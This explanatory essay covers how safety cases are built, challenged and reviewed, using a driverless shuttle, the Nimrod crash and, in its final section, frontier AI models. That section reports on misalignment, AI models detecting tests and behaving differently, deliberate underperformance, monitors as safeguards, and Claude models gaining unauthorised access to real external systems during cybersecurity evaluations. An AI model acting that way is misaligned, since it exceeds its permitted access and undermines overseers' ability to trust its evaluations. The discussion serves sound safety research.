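They tried the method on two scenarios at a real intersection, using recorded speeds, headings, positions and timings. With this data, they reached the same variance with 83% fewer tests in one scenario and 76% fewer in the other than if they had treated every value as equally likely. They also combined the two criteria in a curve that requires more coverage when the tests are further apart. At one point on the curve, coverage must be at least 93.3% for a "residual risk" of 0.02.

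The variance criterion is the most useful part, because it exposes a manufacturer that claims full coverage from a few widely spaced tests. But the curve is only an illustration, and its "residual risk" measures the spacing of the tests, not the chance that someone gets hurt. The thresholds alone are also much too loose to support the shuttle's target of at most one failure in a million encounters, since 99.73% coverage leaves out 2,700 in a million. Most of the failures may occur in rare situations, which add little to the coverage figure.

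The measure also depends on the recorded traffic. If the recordings come from the school holidays, testing for schoolchildren would barely raise the figure.

### Analysis and proof

Design analysis consists of calculations and reviews that engineers do without running the system. A fault tree can show that one damaged cable would disable both braking channels, which many successful track tests might never reveal. Analysis can also show that a requirement is inadequate before anyone builds the part. Its main weakness is that it can miss causes the analysts did not think of.

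A formal proof goes further, because it covers every behaviour that a mathematical model allows. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, explain how one could support the claim "There are no impacts with pedestrians". Their model has four parts:

- If the planning software can't be sure of stopping later, it requests maximum braking now.
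- Pedestrians move no faster than a stated limit.
- The sensors locate every pedestrian within their range, with at most a stated error.
- The brakes deliver what the software requests, within a stated tolerance.

A computer program then checks a proof that no collision can occur if all four hold. This rules out mistakes that tests can easily miss, such as deciding to pass a pedestrian when the decision becomes dangerous only several seconds later.

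Real components sometimes break these rules, so Krook and colleagues turn the proof into a claim about probability. In their example, impacts below 10 km/h may happen at most once in 100,000 hours, and a pedestrian appears once in 1,000 hours on the type of road in question. At most 1% of encounters may therefore end in such an impact. They divide this 1% among the sensing, planning and braking components, which limits how often each may break its rule. Adding the limits is safe even if the components tend to fail together, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. This is an advantage over the shuttle's two channels, whose failure rates the operator can multiply only if the channels fail independently.

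The drawback is that each component has to be much more reliable. The proof also assumes that the sensors locate every pedestrian within range, which is the hardest part to establish and needs other evidence. This assumption is false if a child is hidden behind a van or a neural network fails to recognise a coat. Krook and colleagues also provide no evidence for the limit on pedestrians' speed, and say that someone must validate it for the roads in question. They use simple models to show where a proof would fit in a safety case, but don't carry out a proof for a real vehicle.

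Even so, the approach is worth using for the braking logic because it gives the sensor team an exact requirement they can check against recorded drives before the rest of the shuttle is built.

### The shuttle's evidence, item by item

The table lists invented evidence for the claim that the shuttle fails to brake for a crossing pedestrian at most once in 100 million hours.

| Evidence | Gap it closes | Gap that stays open |
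|---|---|---|
| Stopping-distance calculation and failure analysis | Whether detection at 25 metres is early enough; known causes that could disable both channels | Causes that nobody listed |
| Formal proof of the braking logic | Rare combinations of speed and timing that lead to a wrong decision | Whether real sensors, brakes and pedestrians fit the model |
| One million simulated crossings | Dangerous and unusual situations that nobody can stage | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
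| 300 track tests of the backup channel, without a failure | Whether it fails at most 1 time in 100 with real sensors and brakes | Real people; failures shared with the main channel |
| 30,000 recorded encounters, replayed through the main channel without a miss | Whether it misses at most 1 real pedestrian in 10,000 | Wrong labels; people and weather missing from the recordings |
| 10,000 hours of supervised road tests | Situations missing from the scenario list; how often pedestrians enter the shuttle's path | Rare failures, since there are only about 100 encounters |
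| Records from service | Whether the whole system works with real passengers and streets | Rare failures for many years; the evidence arrives after people are already at risk |

The recorded encounters would cost the most to collect. At one encounter every 100 hours, collecting 30,000 would take 3 million hours of driving. The operator could collect them faster by putting the same sensors on buses and taxis, or by including pedestrians who only come close to the road. If it includes these pedestrians, it has to show that they are as hard to detect as the people who step into the shuttle's path.

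No single piece of evidence demonstrates the target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the evidence as a whole does so only if the two channels fail independently. Engineers can run both channels on the same recordings to see whether the backup detects the pedestrians that are hardest for the main channel to detect. But if the main channel misses nobody in 30,000 encounters, they can't test whether the backup catches the main channel's misses. The operator should therefore list the channels' unproven independence as the largest open gap.

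### After a software update

Suppose the operator updates the shuttle's software every month, and 1,000 shuttles drive about 300,000 hours in that time. If they never fail, the record of that version alone supports a claim of at most 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, a thousand times the target. The operator can claim a lower rate only by using evidence from earlier versions, which requires a reason to believe that the new version is no worse.

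Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a new version must drive, depending on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. The new version needs no further driving if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, about 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure.

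The last figure is odd, because the old version needed only 69 million miles in total. The new version needs more because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old one met its engineering goal, but has only the comparison to go on for the new one. Quite small doubts about an update can therefore add more miles to the requirement than the old record saves. If design evidence justifies the same 90% confidence in the new version, the assessor would do better to start again from that.

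A change of surroundings raises the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving soon adds almost nothing. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

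Other kinds of evidence are easier to keep current after an update. Engineers can replay recorded drives through a new detector and rerun the simulations within days. They can recheck a proof if the braking logic has changed. Tests of the brakes themselves remain valid as long as the brakes, tyres and weight stay the same. Gyllenhammar and colleagues expect simulation and formal methods to suit frequent releases, but question whether field tests can keep up. They also note that hazard analysis is still mainly manual, so a monthly schedule may leave too little time to repeat it.

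The operator must also decide which evidence an update affects, and may decide wrongly. Waymo's school-bus problem, for example, appeared after a change to the software's predictions of other road users. An operator that repeated only the prediction tests after such a change could miss the problem. The safer policy is to rerun every automated test after every update and require an argument for skipping any slower tests.

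The operator can then release the update in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a small deployment limits the early risk and the fleet grows as evidence of safe operation accumulates. If 20 shuttles ran the new version for two weeks, they would drive 2,800 hours and meet about 28 pedestrians in their path. Twenty-eight successful stops would support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 10% per encounter. The trial could reveal a serious fault before it reached the other 980 shuttles, but it would be very unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 encounters.

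## How a safety case is challenged and reviewed

A safety case protects people only if someone looks hard for its mistakes. Nobody did this for the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet's safety case had been completed about a year and a half earlier. It had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the official findings quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

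### What the Nimrod case missed

Fuel most probably overflowed from a valve while XV230 was refuelling in mid-air, ran back along the fuselage, seeped into an enclosed bay and touched a pipe that carried air at about 400 degrees. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that the valve and the pipe were both working as designed. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). But the safety case was wrong about that bay regardless of what started the fire.

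The Nimrod Safety Case said that a fire detection and suppression system protected the bay, but the bay had neither. It said the pipe was in use only while the engines started, although crews used it throughout each flight to supply air conditioning. It relied on insulation that had gaps and was in poor condition in places. It also put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the fleet was having about one a fortnight.

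Three organisations let these errors through, according to the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the hot pipe hazard, and gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. The Ministry of Defence's project team didn't read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire risk from the pipe as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

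The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have noticed the errors, but few of them knew the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They still assumed this after a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was finished.

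The worst of these errors would have been easy to find. Anyone who looked into the bay could have seen that it had no fire suppression system. The accident is therefore strong evidence that a signature on a safety case does not mean anyone reviewed it, but weaker evidence about whether a well-written argument can mislead a careful reviewer.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that asking people to prove a system safe misleads them. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that it is always possible to produce evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. Because of confirmation bias, people with this goal look for evidence that supports their conclusion and interpret what they find in its favour. For example, when the shuttle detects a dummy late in low sun, an engineer with a safety case to finish may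 blame a dirty lens and discard the run, while a colleague whose job is to find dangers would repeat it.

Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of arguments for their safety. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

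In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argues that reviewers may not correct the bias of a safety case's authors because they can share it, and that review can't help when the methods of analysis are inadequate. Her example is a new air traffic control standard that many experts on both sides of the Atlantic had vetted. Her team easily found important cases that the standard's supporting analysis had missed, and she thought its probabilities, especially those for human behaviour, had come "from thin air". She would prefer regulators to prescribe tasks such as hazard analysis.

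Another contributor to the list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic bias among the assessors he knew who worked with safety cases. He pointed out that some companies present the same case for the same equipment both to aviation regulators and under safety-case rules. This is a fair point about the paperwork, but assessors would find it hard to notice a bias that most of them share.

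Leveson overstates the findings of Haddon-Cave's Nimrod inquiry when she writes that it placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave blamed old design flaws, budget cuts, reorganisation and careless work, and recommended that the ministry keep safety cases in an improved form. But he agreed with her about the bias, and listed "self-fulfilling prophesies" among the common faults of military safety cases.

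Prescribed tasks don't remove the bias either, since an engineer can carry out a hazard analysis hoping to find nothing. According to Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020), Leveson said in a 2020 talk that hazard analysis can find problems but can't prove that none exist, and that the goal should be exploration. The best reply to her objection is to adopt that goal and build the safety case so that people can challenge it. The people who write it should have to record the reasons it might be wrong, and should get credit for finding them.

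### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

A defeater is a specific reason why part of an argument might be wrong. For example, a safety case might claim that the shuttle detects crossing pedestrians at 25 metres, based on track tests with dummies. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording in which the shuttle detected someone at only 12 metres. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as that dummies may be easier to detect than people. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as that the logger that measured the distances was inaccurate.

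In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein described in a 2015 report for Carnegie Mellon University, confidence in a claim grows as engineers identify and rule out defeaters, or reasons to doubt it. They ask what could make the claim false and look for evidence to confirm or rule out each possibility. They also challenge that evidence, because a defeater that seems to have been ruled out may still apply. If they can't eliminate a defeater, they have to change the design, weaken the claim or openly accept the doubt.

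Evidence is therefore useful to the extent that it eliminates defeaters. A thousand track tests in sunshine eliminate few defeaters, and another would eliminate none, so one test in heavy rain may be more useful than all thousand.

The proportion of known defeaters eliminated is an unreliable measure of progress. A claim with nine of its ten known defeaters eliminated scores better than one with two of three, but the remaining defeater may be one that leads to a death. An author can also improve the score by adding trivial defeaters that are easy to dismiss, and the count leaves out every defeater that nobody has thought of.

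### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby made defeaters a standard part of the safety case in Assurance 2.0, their extension of the Claims-Argument-Evidence notation. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe the five kinds of step it allows. The examples here are for the shuttle:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise: "safe for pedestrians" becomes "at most one failure to brake in 100 million hours".
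- Substitution replaces one claim with another, such as a claim about stopping on the street with one about stopping on the test track.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as detection and braking.
- Calculation derives a figure, such as the stopping distance.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test result or analysis.

An argument that substitutes track results for street results needs a side claim that the streets are no more slippery than the track. When the argument uses only a few kinds of step, a reviewer knows what to ask at each one. Every defeater, or reason to doubt the argument, must be either answered or recorded in the case as an accepted residual risk.

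Chen and colleagues, of the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, say that Assurance 2.0 still has no standard way to check that a case covers everything relevant, that large cases take a lot of manual work, and that people from different disciplines struggle to read them. Their template divides development into requirements, testing and the period after release, and splits each into smaller stages. At every stage, engineers look for claims and defeaters under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment.

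The headings are useful prompts. "Measurement", for example, might lead someone to question the shuttle's logger. But the headings can't make a case complete, as Chen and colleagues hope they will, because an engineer can fill in all six and still forget people who are crouching.

### Three defeaters against the shuttle's case

Suppose a reviewer discovers that the logger used in the track tests records positions 0.2 seconds late. This undermines the evidence for detection at 25 metres. Engineers can measure the distance with a tape, and find that it is really about 22.8 metres. The shuttle still stops in time on a level wet road, where it needs 21 metres, but it must now be able to brake at 3.6 metres per second squared instead of the 3.2 assumed in the safety case. On the steepest street it manages only about 3, so the operator lowers the speed limit there to 35 km/h, which reduces the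 stopping distance to less than 21 metres. This removes the defeater, provided that someone checks the logger again whenever its software changes.

The second defeater is that the two braking channels may fail together, which undercuts the calculation that multiplies their failure rates. Engineers can weaken this defeater by recreating conditions that are hard for the main channel, such as low sun and road spray. If the main channel misses one dummy in ten under those conditions, 3,000 staged encounters will produce about 300 misses and take about 250 hours at one encounter every five minutes. If the backup brakes in all 300 cases, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of such cases, which is what the calculation requires.

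The result covers only the conditions engineers staged. If a cause nobody thought of blinded both channels in 1% of the main channel's misses on real streets, the overall failure rate would roughly double. The operator can't rule this out before release, so it has to state the doubt beside the top claim.

The third defeater comes from another city, where a shuttle with the same detector didn't register a woman until it was 12 metres away, because she was bending down to pick up her shopping. This rebuts the claim, and no argument can answer it, so the operator has to retrain the detector or lower the speed limit until the shuttle can stop in 12 metres. Tests with bending dummies can show whether retraining has fixed this problem. If the detector also registers kneeling and crouching dummies, there is less reason to worry that other postures confuse it, but nobody can test every posture.

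The operator should accept that last doubt only on the stated terms that a named manager signs for it and that any detection closer than 21 metres in service reopens the claim. This residual doubt differs from the residual risk of a child running out from behind a van. The operator knows about that risk and can estimate how often it will happen, whereas the doubt is about whether the estimates are right.

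### The York method

Developers often leave reviewers to find such problems, but reviewers see the case when the design is nearly finished and changes are expensive. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes a method, developed at the University of York, in which developers challenge their own safety argument as they write it.

The developers of a safety case first write one level of its argument about risk. Before adding another level, they look for significant challenges to it, choose a response to each one and carry it out. They can rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, add a separate confidence argument, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or arrange to monitor for the problem. They repeat these four stages until evidence supports every claim. The fifth stage is independent review, which can also take place at the end of any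 earlier cycle. In the sixth, the developers monitor the system in service and update the case.

Hawkins illustrates the method with an infusion pump that gives patients insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the hazard log lists three hazards: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. The authors find five challenges:

| Challenge | Response |
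|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | A confidence argument about the engineers, reviews and document control |
| A user may modify the pump | A rebuttal, based on tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof |
| People may not use the pump as the guide describes | An operational argument based on training and audits |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | A confidence argument about how the team identified hazards, and a system for users to report new ones |
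| Earlier pumps have caused allergic reactions | A fourth hazard in the log, with its own safety claim |

The last challenge is the most valuable because it adds a real danger that the original argument left out. It should also make a reviewer suspicious of the response above it, because the process for identifying hazards missed one that was known from other pumps. Anyone who argues that the process is rigorous needs to explain how that happened. The rebuttal about tampering is also fairly weak, since the tests only cover the kinds of tampering that testers tried.

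Hawkins advises authors to record defeated challenges but hide them from the main diagram, so that readers can follow the argument about risk. This is sensible as long as reviewers can open the record, because a badly answered challenge is one of the best places to start looking for weaknesses in the argument. The method answers much of Leveson's criticism in principle, but so far the evidence for it is this one simplified example. Hawkins plans to test it on more complex systems and with independent developers.

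### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers want to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim. Assessors estimate their confidence in each piece of evidence and each step of reasoning, and a formula or Bayesian network combines the estimates.

BlackBerry QNX, a supplier of safety-critical software, describes how rough inputs such as "about 60%" and "about 75%" can produce an overall confidence of 78.73662772635%. Rounding would remove the extra digits, but the method that produced them may also be wrong. Graydon and Holloway studied the proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents usually presented one example with a plausible answer, and seldom ran controlled experiments or checked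 their methods against historical cases.

A plausible example proves little about a formula for combining confidence figures, because the formula can still fail badly in other cases. Suppose a safety case covers 20 hazards. The assessor has 99% confidence in the argument about 19 of them, but nobody has dealt with the last one, a fire risk like the Nimrod's hot pipe. A formula that averages the figures, with zero for the last hazard, gives a reassuring 94% even though the fire risk is uncontrolled.

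Multiplying the figures avoids this mistake, since the result is zero. But if each of the 20 arguments is given 99% confidence, multiplication gives 82% overall. If a more careful team divides the same dangers into 100 hazards and has 99% confidence in its argument for each, the overall figure falls to 37%. The more thorough team gets a lower figure because the formula treats the doubts as independent.

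Defenders reply that people make these judgements anyway, and that stating them as numbers lets others scrutinise them. BlackBerry QNX acknowledges that an argument without numbers leaves less scope for sensitivity analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby also have assessors judge whether the argument is sound before calculating anything, so the untreated hazard would stop the process at that point.

Confidence scores are useful for comparisons within one case, such as whether another month of track tests would remove more doubt than checking the logger. Graydon and Holloway's criticism is a decisive reason not to use them as a pass mark. A regulator should not approve a shuttle because its confidence score is above 95%, since nobody has shown that systems with such scores are safer than those with lower ones.

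### Do safety cases make systems safer?

The evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, and some leading researchers on safety cases say so. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) found little serious research into whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main study it cites, by Rinehart, identified seven claims that supporters make, such as that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer an efficient route to certification. That study relied entirely on published literature and interviews, and engineers who have spent years writing safety cases may sincerely overestimate their value.

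Reports of successful projects don't settle the question either. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call them little more than detailed anecdotes, and the systems differ too much to compare. A controlled trial would be very hard to run because few companies would pay to assure the same product twice. Few safety cases are public, so outsiders can't easily count how many contain fallacies or check whether the systems those cases cover later had accidents.

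There is better evidence that safety cases go wrong in the same ways in different industries. In *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003) criticised most safety reports from British chemical plants for describing the safety management system without showing that it suited the plant's hazards, and many for trying to present a favourable picture of the site. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias and poor guidance on writing arguments among the published criticisms, and notes that little was known about the views of the experts who use safety cases. None of these sources measures how common the faults are.

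Leveson says there is almost no evidence that safety cases are effective. That is fair, but her own method, STPA, needs the same scrutiny. STPA looks for unsafe interactions between components as well as failures. Her slides describe an analysis of an American missile defence system that found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single project reported by a developer of the method. The two approaches are compatible, since the shuttle's operator could use STPA to find hazards and a safety case to explain how it controls them.

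Habli, Alexander and Hawkins recommend watching engineers at work and comparing rival theories about what safety cases do. One theory is that writing the argument makes engineers understand their system better, and another is that it takes their time away from design. Both could be true in different companies.

### Who should review the case

Although QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE Systems, its review failed because its staff didn't read the reports and the person it sent to the critical handover meeting was badly briefed. Independence removes some reasons to overlook a problem, but a reviewer also needs time, expertise and access to the real system.

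Tim Kelly, who developed much of the theory behind GSN, warned in 2008 that the skills needed to criticise a safety case get less attention than those needed to write one. Conlin and colleagues divide the reviewer's work into two tasks. The first is to judge whether the argument would justify the claim if its facts were true. The second is to check the facts, including whether people really do what the documents describe. The shuttle's reviewer can do the first task in an office, but for the second should visit the depot at six in the morning and watch someone clean the sensors.

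The operator usually pays for the review, so the reviewer has more reason to be agreeable than a regulator would. After the Nimrod inquiry, Britain created the Military Aviation Authority to provide independent regulation and oversight, according to Defence Equipment & Support, the Ministry of Defence's procurement organisation. If an operator hires its own reviewer, it should at least publish what the reviewer read, which claims they tried to refute and where they disagreed with the authors.

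Two reviewers who work separately can also provide a rough estimate of how many faults they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 faults in the shuttle's case and the other finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the faults that the first found, so may have found about half of all the faults. Since the second found 10, that suggests a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate is probably too low, because both reviewers will tend to notice the obvious faults and overlook the subtle ones. It may be far too low if they have the same training and used to work for the same company.

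### Language models as authors and reviewers

Updating a large safety case is slow, and Chen and colleagues want to automate more of it. Their spreadsheet templates are meant to feed software that draws the final diagrams. In 2025, another group went further and tested language models on deriving safety requirements for vehicles.

Drafting is the easier part to automate, and probably the less valuable. The Nimrod's safety case had plenty of text, but it described a fire suppression system that didn't exist. A language model that has never seen the aircraft could make the same mistake just as fluently and much faster. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also raise the possibility that safety cases work by making engineers think about their system. If so, an operator that automates the writing could lose the main benefit.

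Language models are more promising as critics, because a person can check each objection before acting on it. But they can accept claims too readily. The model in Jang's test tended to follow the operators' accounts of crashes, and a safety case is also an operator's account, usually a more polished one. If a similar model wrote the case, the reviewing model may also miss its mistakes, since coding agents often make the same ones.

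An operator can test a model before relying on it by planting known faults in a copy of the safety case, such as a wrong stopping distance or a missing assumption. Suppose the model finds 16 of 20 planted faults but raises 200 objections in all. An engineer who spends 15 minutes on each objection needs 50 hours to review them. That may be worth the time for a shuttle that carries passengers every day, but the test doesn't show that the model would find faults nobody knew how to plant, so a person still has to inspect the vehicle.

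## Applying the criteria to frontier AI models

Suppose the shuttle's operator replaces its remote assistants with a general-purpose language model that uses the camera images to answer the shuttle's queries. The operator can still write a safety case because the model has one job on known streets. It can test the model on thousands of pictures of school buses and count the wrong answers. The company that trained the model has a harder task. Other customers use the same model to write software, summarise medical notes or plan chemistry experiments, and nobody can list all the uses or their hazards. Nobody wrote a requirement for how the model should recognise a stop arm, so a reviewer cannot trace a safety goal through a requirement to a test.

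Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, therefore concentrate on a few catastrophic harms. A model might help someone make a biological weapon. It might also be misaligned, pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and work against those developers. The questions about concept, development, assumptions and evidence still apply to such a model, but so far the answers are much weaker than they were for the shuttle.

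### The 2024 proposal

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposed that developers write a safety case before each major decision about a model, such as whether to release it. An independent party would review the case, and a board or regulator would use it to decide. The case would consist of objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope. It would start from the presumption that the model is unsafe, and it would have to argue about outcomes rather than only show that the developer followed good practice.

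The scope replaces the shuttle's ODD. It specifies who can use the model and in what ways, but need not name a use. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model, and the case expires once improvements exceed a stated buffer, which includes a year of expected progress in prompting and in the software people build around the model. An expiry condition is a good idea, but it is harder to monitor than an ODD because developers have no sensor, like the shuttle's for fog, to detect when users have found a better way to get dangerous help from a model.

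The sketch's objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 10⁻⁷ per year. By the rule of 3/n, demonstrating this directly would take 30 million years without such an event, so the figure has to be supported by an argument instead. The sketch uses an "inability argument", which is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Experts identify red lines, which are capabilities that would make such harm possible, and tests show that the model has not crossed them.

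Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their sketch would be sufficient. Its obvious gap is that nobody knows how to turn a model's failure on a virus design test into a yearly probability of 1,000 deaths. Engineers of driverless cars face a similar gap between a detector's error rate and a collision rate, but they can at least calculate how a missed pedestrian leads to a crash.

Several companies have safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set capability thresholds and specify what to do when a model reaches them. A common mistake is to show that a model is below every threshold without showing that the thresholds are in the right place. The proposal fixes this by requiring the safety case to justify the thresholds too.

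### The critique from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, think that this work uses the name "safety case" but omits most of the method. Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, calls the results "alignment safety cases". It points out that the 2024 proposal and its successors justify safety cases by their use in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. That justification holds only if safety cases for AI also use those industries' methods. Even then, it is modest, since Habli himself had found little serious research on whether safety cases make systems safer.

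Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of alignment safety cases, which mostly justify a release after the model is finished. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development rather than a test passed at the end. Testing engines against bird strikes is only one of many steps.

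Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. In one published sketch, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. Another proposal would have regulators read a "risk case", an argument that the model is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This objection is weaker than the others, because a risk case is a collection of defeaters, which reviewers need regardless of what the ministry decided.

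Habli and other York researchers offered an alternative in 2025, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. "Balanced" means that the case covers safety alongside other ethical issues, such as privacy and equity, and states the trade-offs openly. "Integrated" means that it connects the social, ethical and technical parts of the argument so that a reader can trace them and see who is accountable. "Grounded" means that it follows long-established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk. The argument covers the whole system in which people use the AI, and the researchers intend it for frontier models as well as narrow ones.

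This approach suits the shuttle's language model well, because the operator can trace how a wrong answer about a stop arm could endanger a child crossing the road. It helps the model's developer less, because when the public can use a model for anything, the whole system includes strangers' laboratories and computer networks, which the developer can only guess about. The BIG argument helps organise a safety case but does not provide the missing measurements.

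### Limited capability, safeguards and trained behaviour

For a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues suggest three substitutes for the shuttle's safety concept: the model can't cause catastrophic harm, safeguards would stop the harm, or the model wouldn't use its dangerous capabilities. The misalignment section of the *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses all three. Its eight claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely.

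Limited capability is the best of the three while it lasts, because it holds whatever the model is trying to do and whoever is using it. The shuttle's speed limit has the same advantage, but the operator chooses that limit, whereas a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, and may not find out everything. People who have seen the same model can also disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic expects trouble to start when the pace of progress around doubles. It said in August that this had not happened, but that it was less confident in the assessment. METR, which evaluates frontier models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated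 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold already.

Safeguards include filters on what users can ask, limits on what the model can reach, and monitors that flag suspicious activity. As with the shuttle's backup channel, their value depends on whether they work when everything else has failed. Anthropic claims only that catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if its models did have unknown, pervasive misalignment. Its argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

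That claim is about trained behaviour, where engineers have the least to inspect. A frontier model, like an end-to-end driving model, has no separate parts to check. Developers can describe how they want a model to behave and train it accordingly, but the description doesn't specify the model's parts.

The report improves on many older safety cases by stating, as its seventh claim, that the "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the list of dangers is good enough. In the shuttle's case, the equivalent would be the side claim about the list of hazards. Writers often leave this claim out, but including it lets reviewers challenge it directly.

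### What careful development can show

Feakins and colleagues give examples of decisions that a through-life case would cover. A developer might remove material on chemical and biological weapons from the training data. Before anyone builds a new type of model, managers might ask whether better performance is worth making the model's written reasoning harder to follow. Such decisions leave records that an auditor can check.

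Events in 2026 support the complaint that a safety case written for a model's release comes too late. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's staff were already using its most capable model heavily in August, although it had not been released. Some harm happens during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

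The comparison with aircraft engines is less convincing because an engineer who thickens a fan blade can calculate what happens when a bird hits it, whereas nobody can yet calculate how a change to the training data will affect what a model does in an unfamiliar situation. A record of careful decisions therefore supports less confidence in a model than in an engine. Habli and colleagues described an "inductive gap" between process and behaviour in ordinary software, and that gap is wider for frontier models. Developers need through-life evidence, but they still have to test the finished model.

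The critique also fits the early sketches better than the newest documents. One supporting claim in Anthropic's August report is that the specific processes that produced its models were "somewhat unlikely" to have caused unknown pervasive misalignment. This is a cautiously worded argument about how the product was made.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Unlike a brake, a frontier model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence about behaviour in use. Capability tests can also understate what a model can do, either because the model does worse than it could or because the testers didn't find the best way to use it.

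Anthropic lists several of these doubts as limitations of its report: the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, evaluation awareness may be more common, and some misalignment may appear only in circumstances that are hard to find. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that when companies report results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

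The operator can compare dummies with real pedestrians by measuring how far away the sensors detect each. For a frontier model, developers would need to compare its behaviour in the test with its behaviour when it is sure that nobody is testing it. They can study how it behaves in ordinary use, but the stakes there are mostly low, and they have no direct way to observe how it would use a chance to cause a catastrophe.

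More ordinary assumptions can fail too. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which included the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and Anthropic found no other case as serious.

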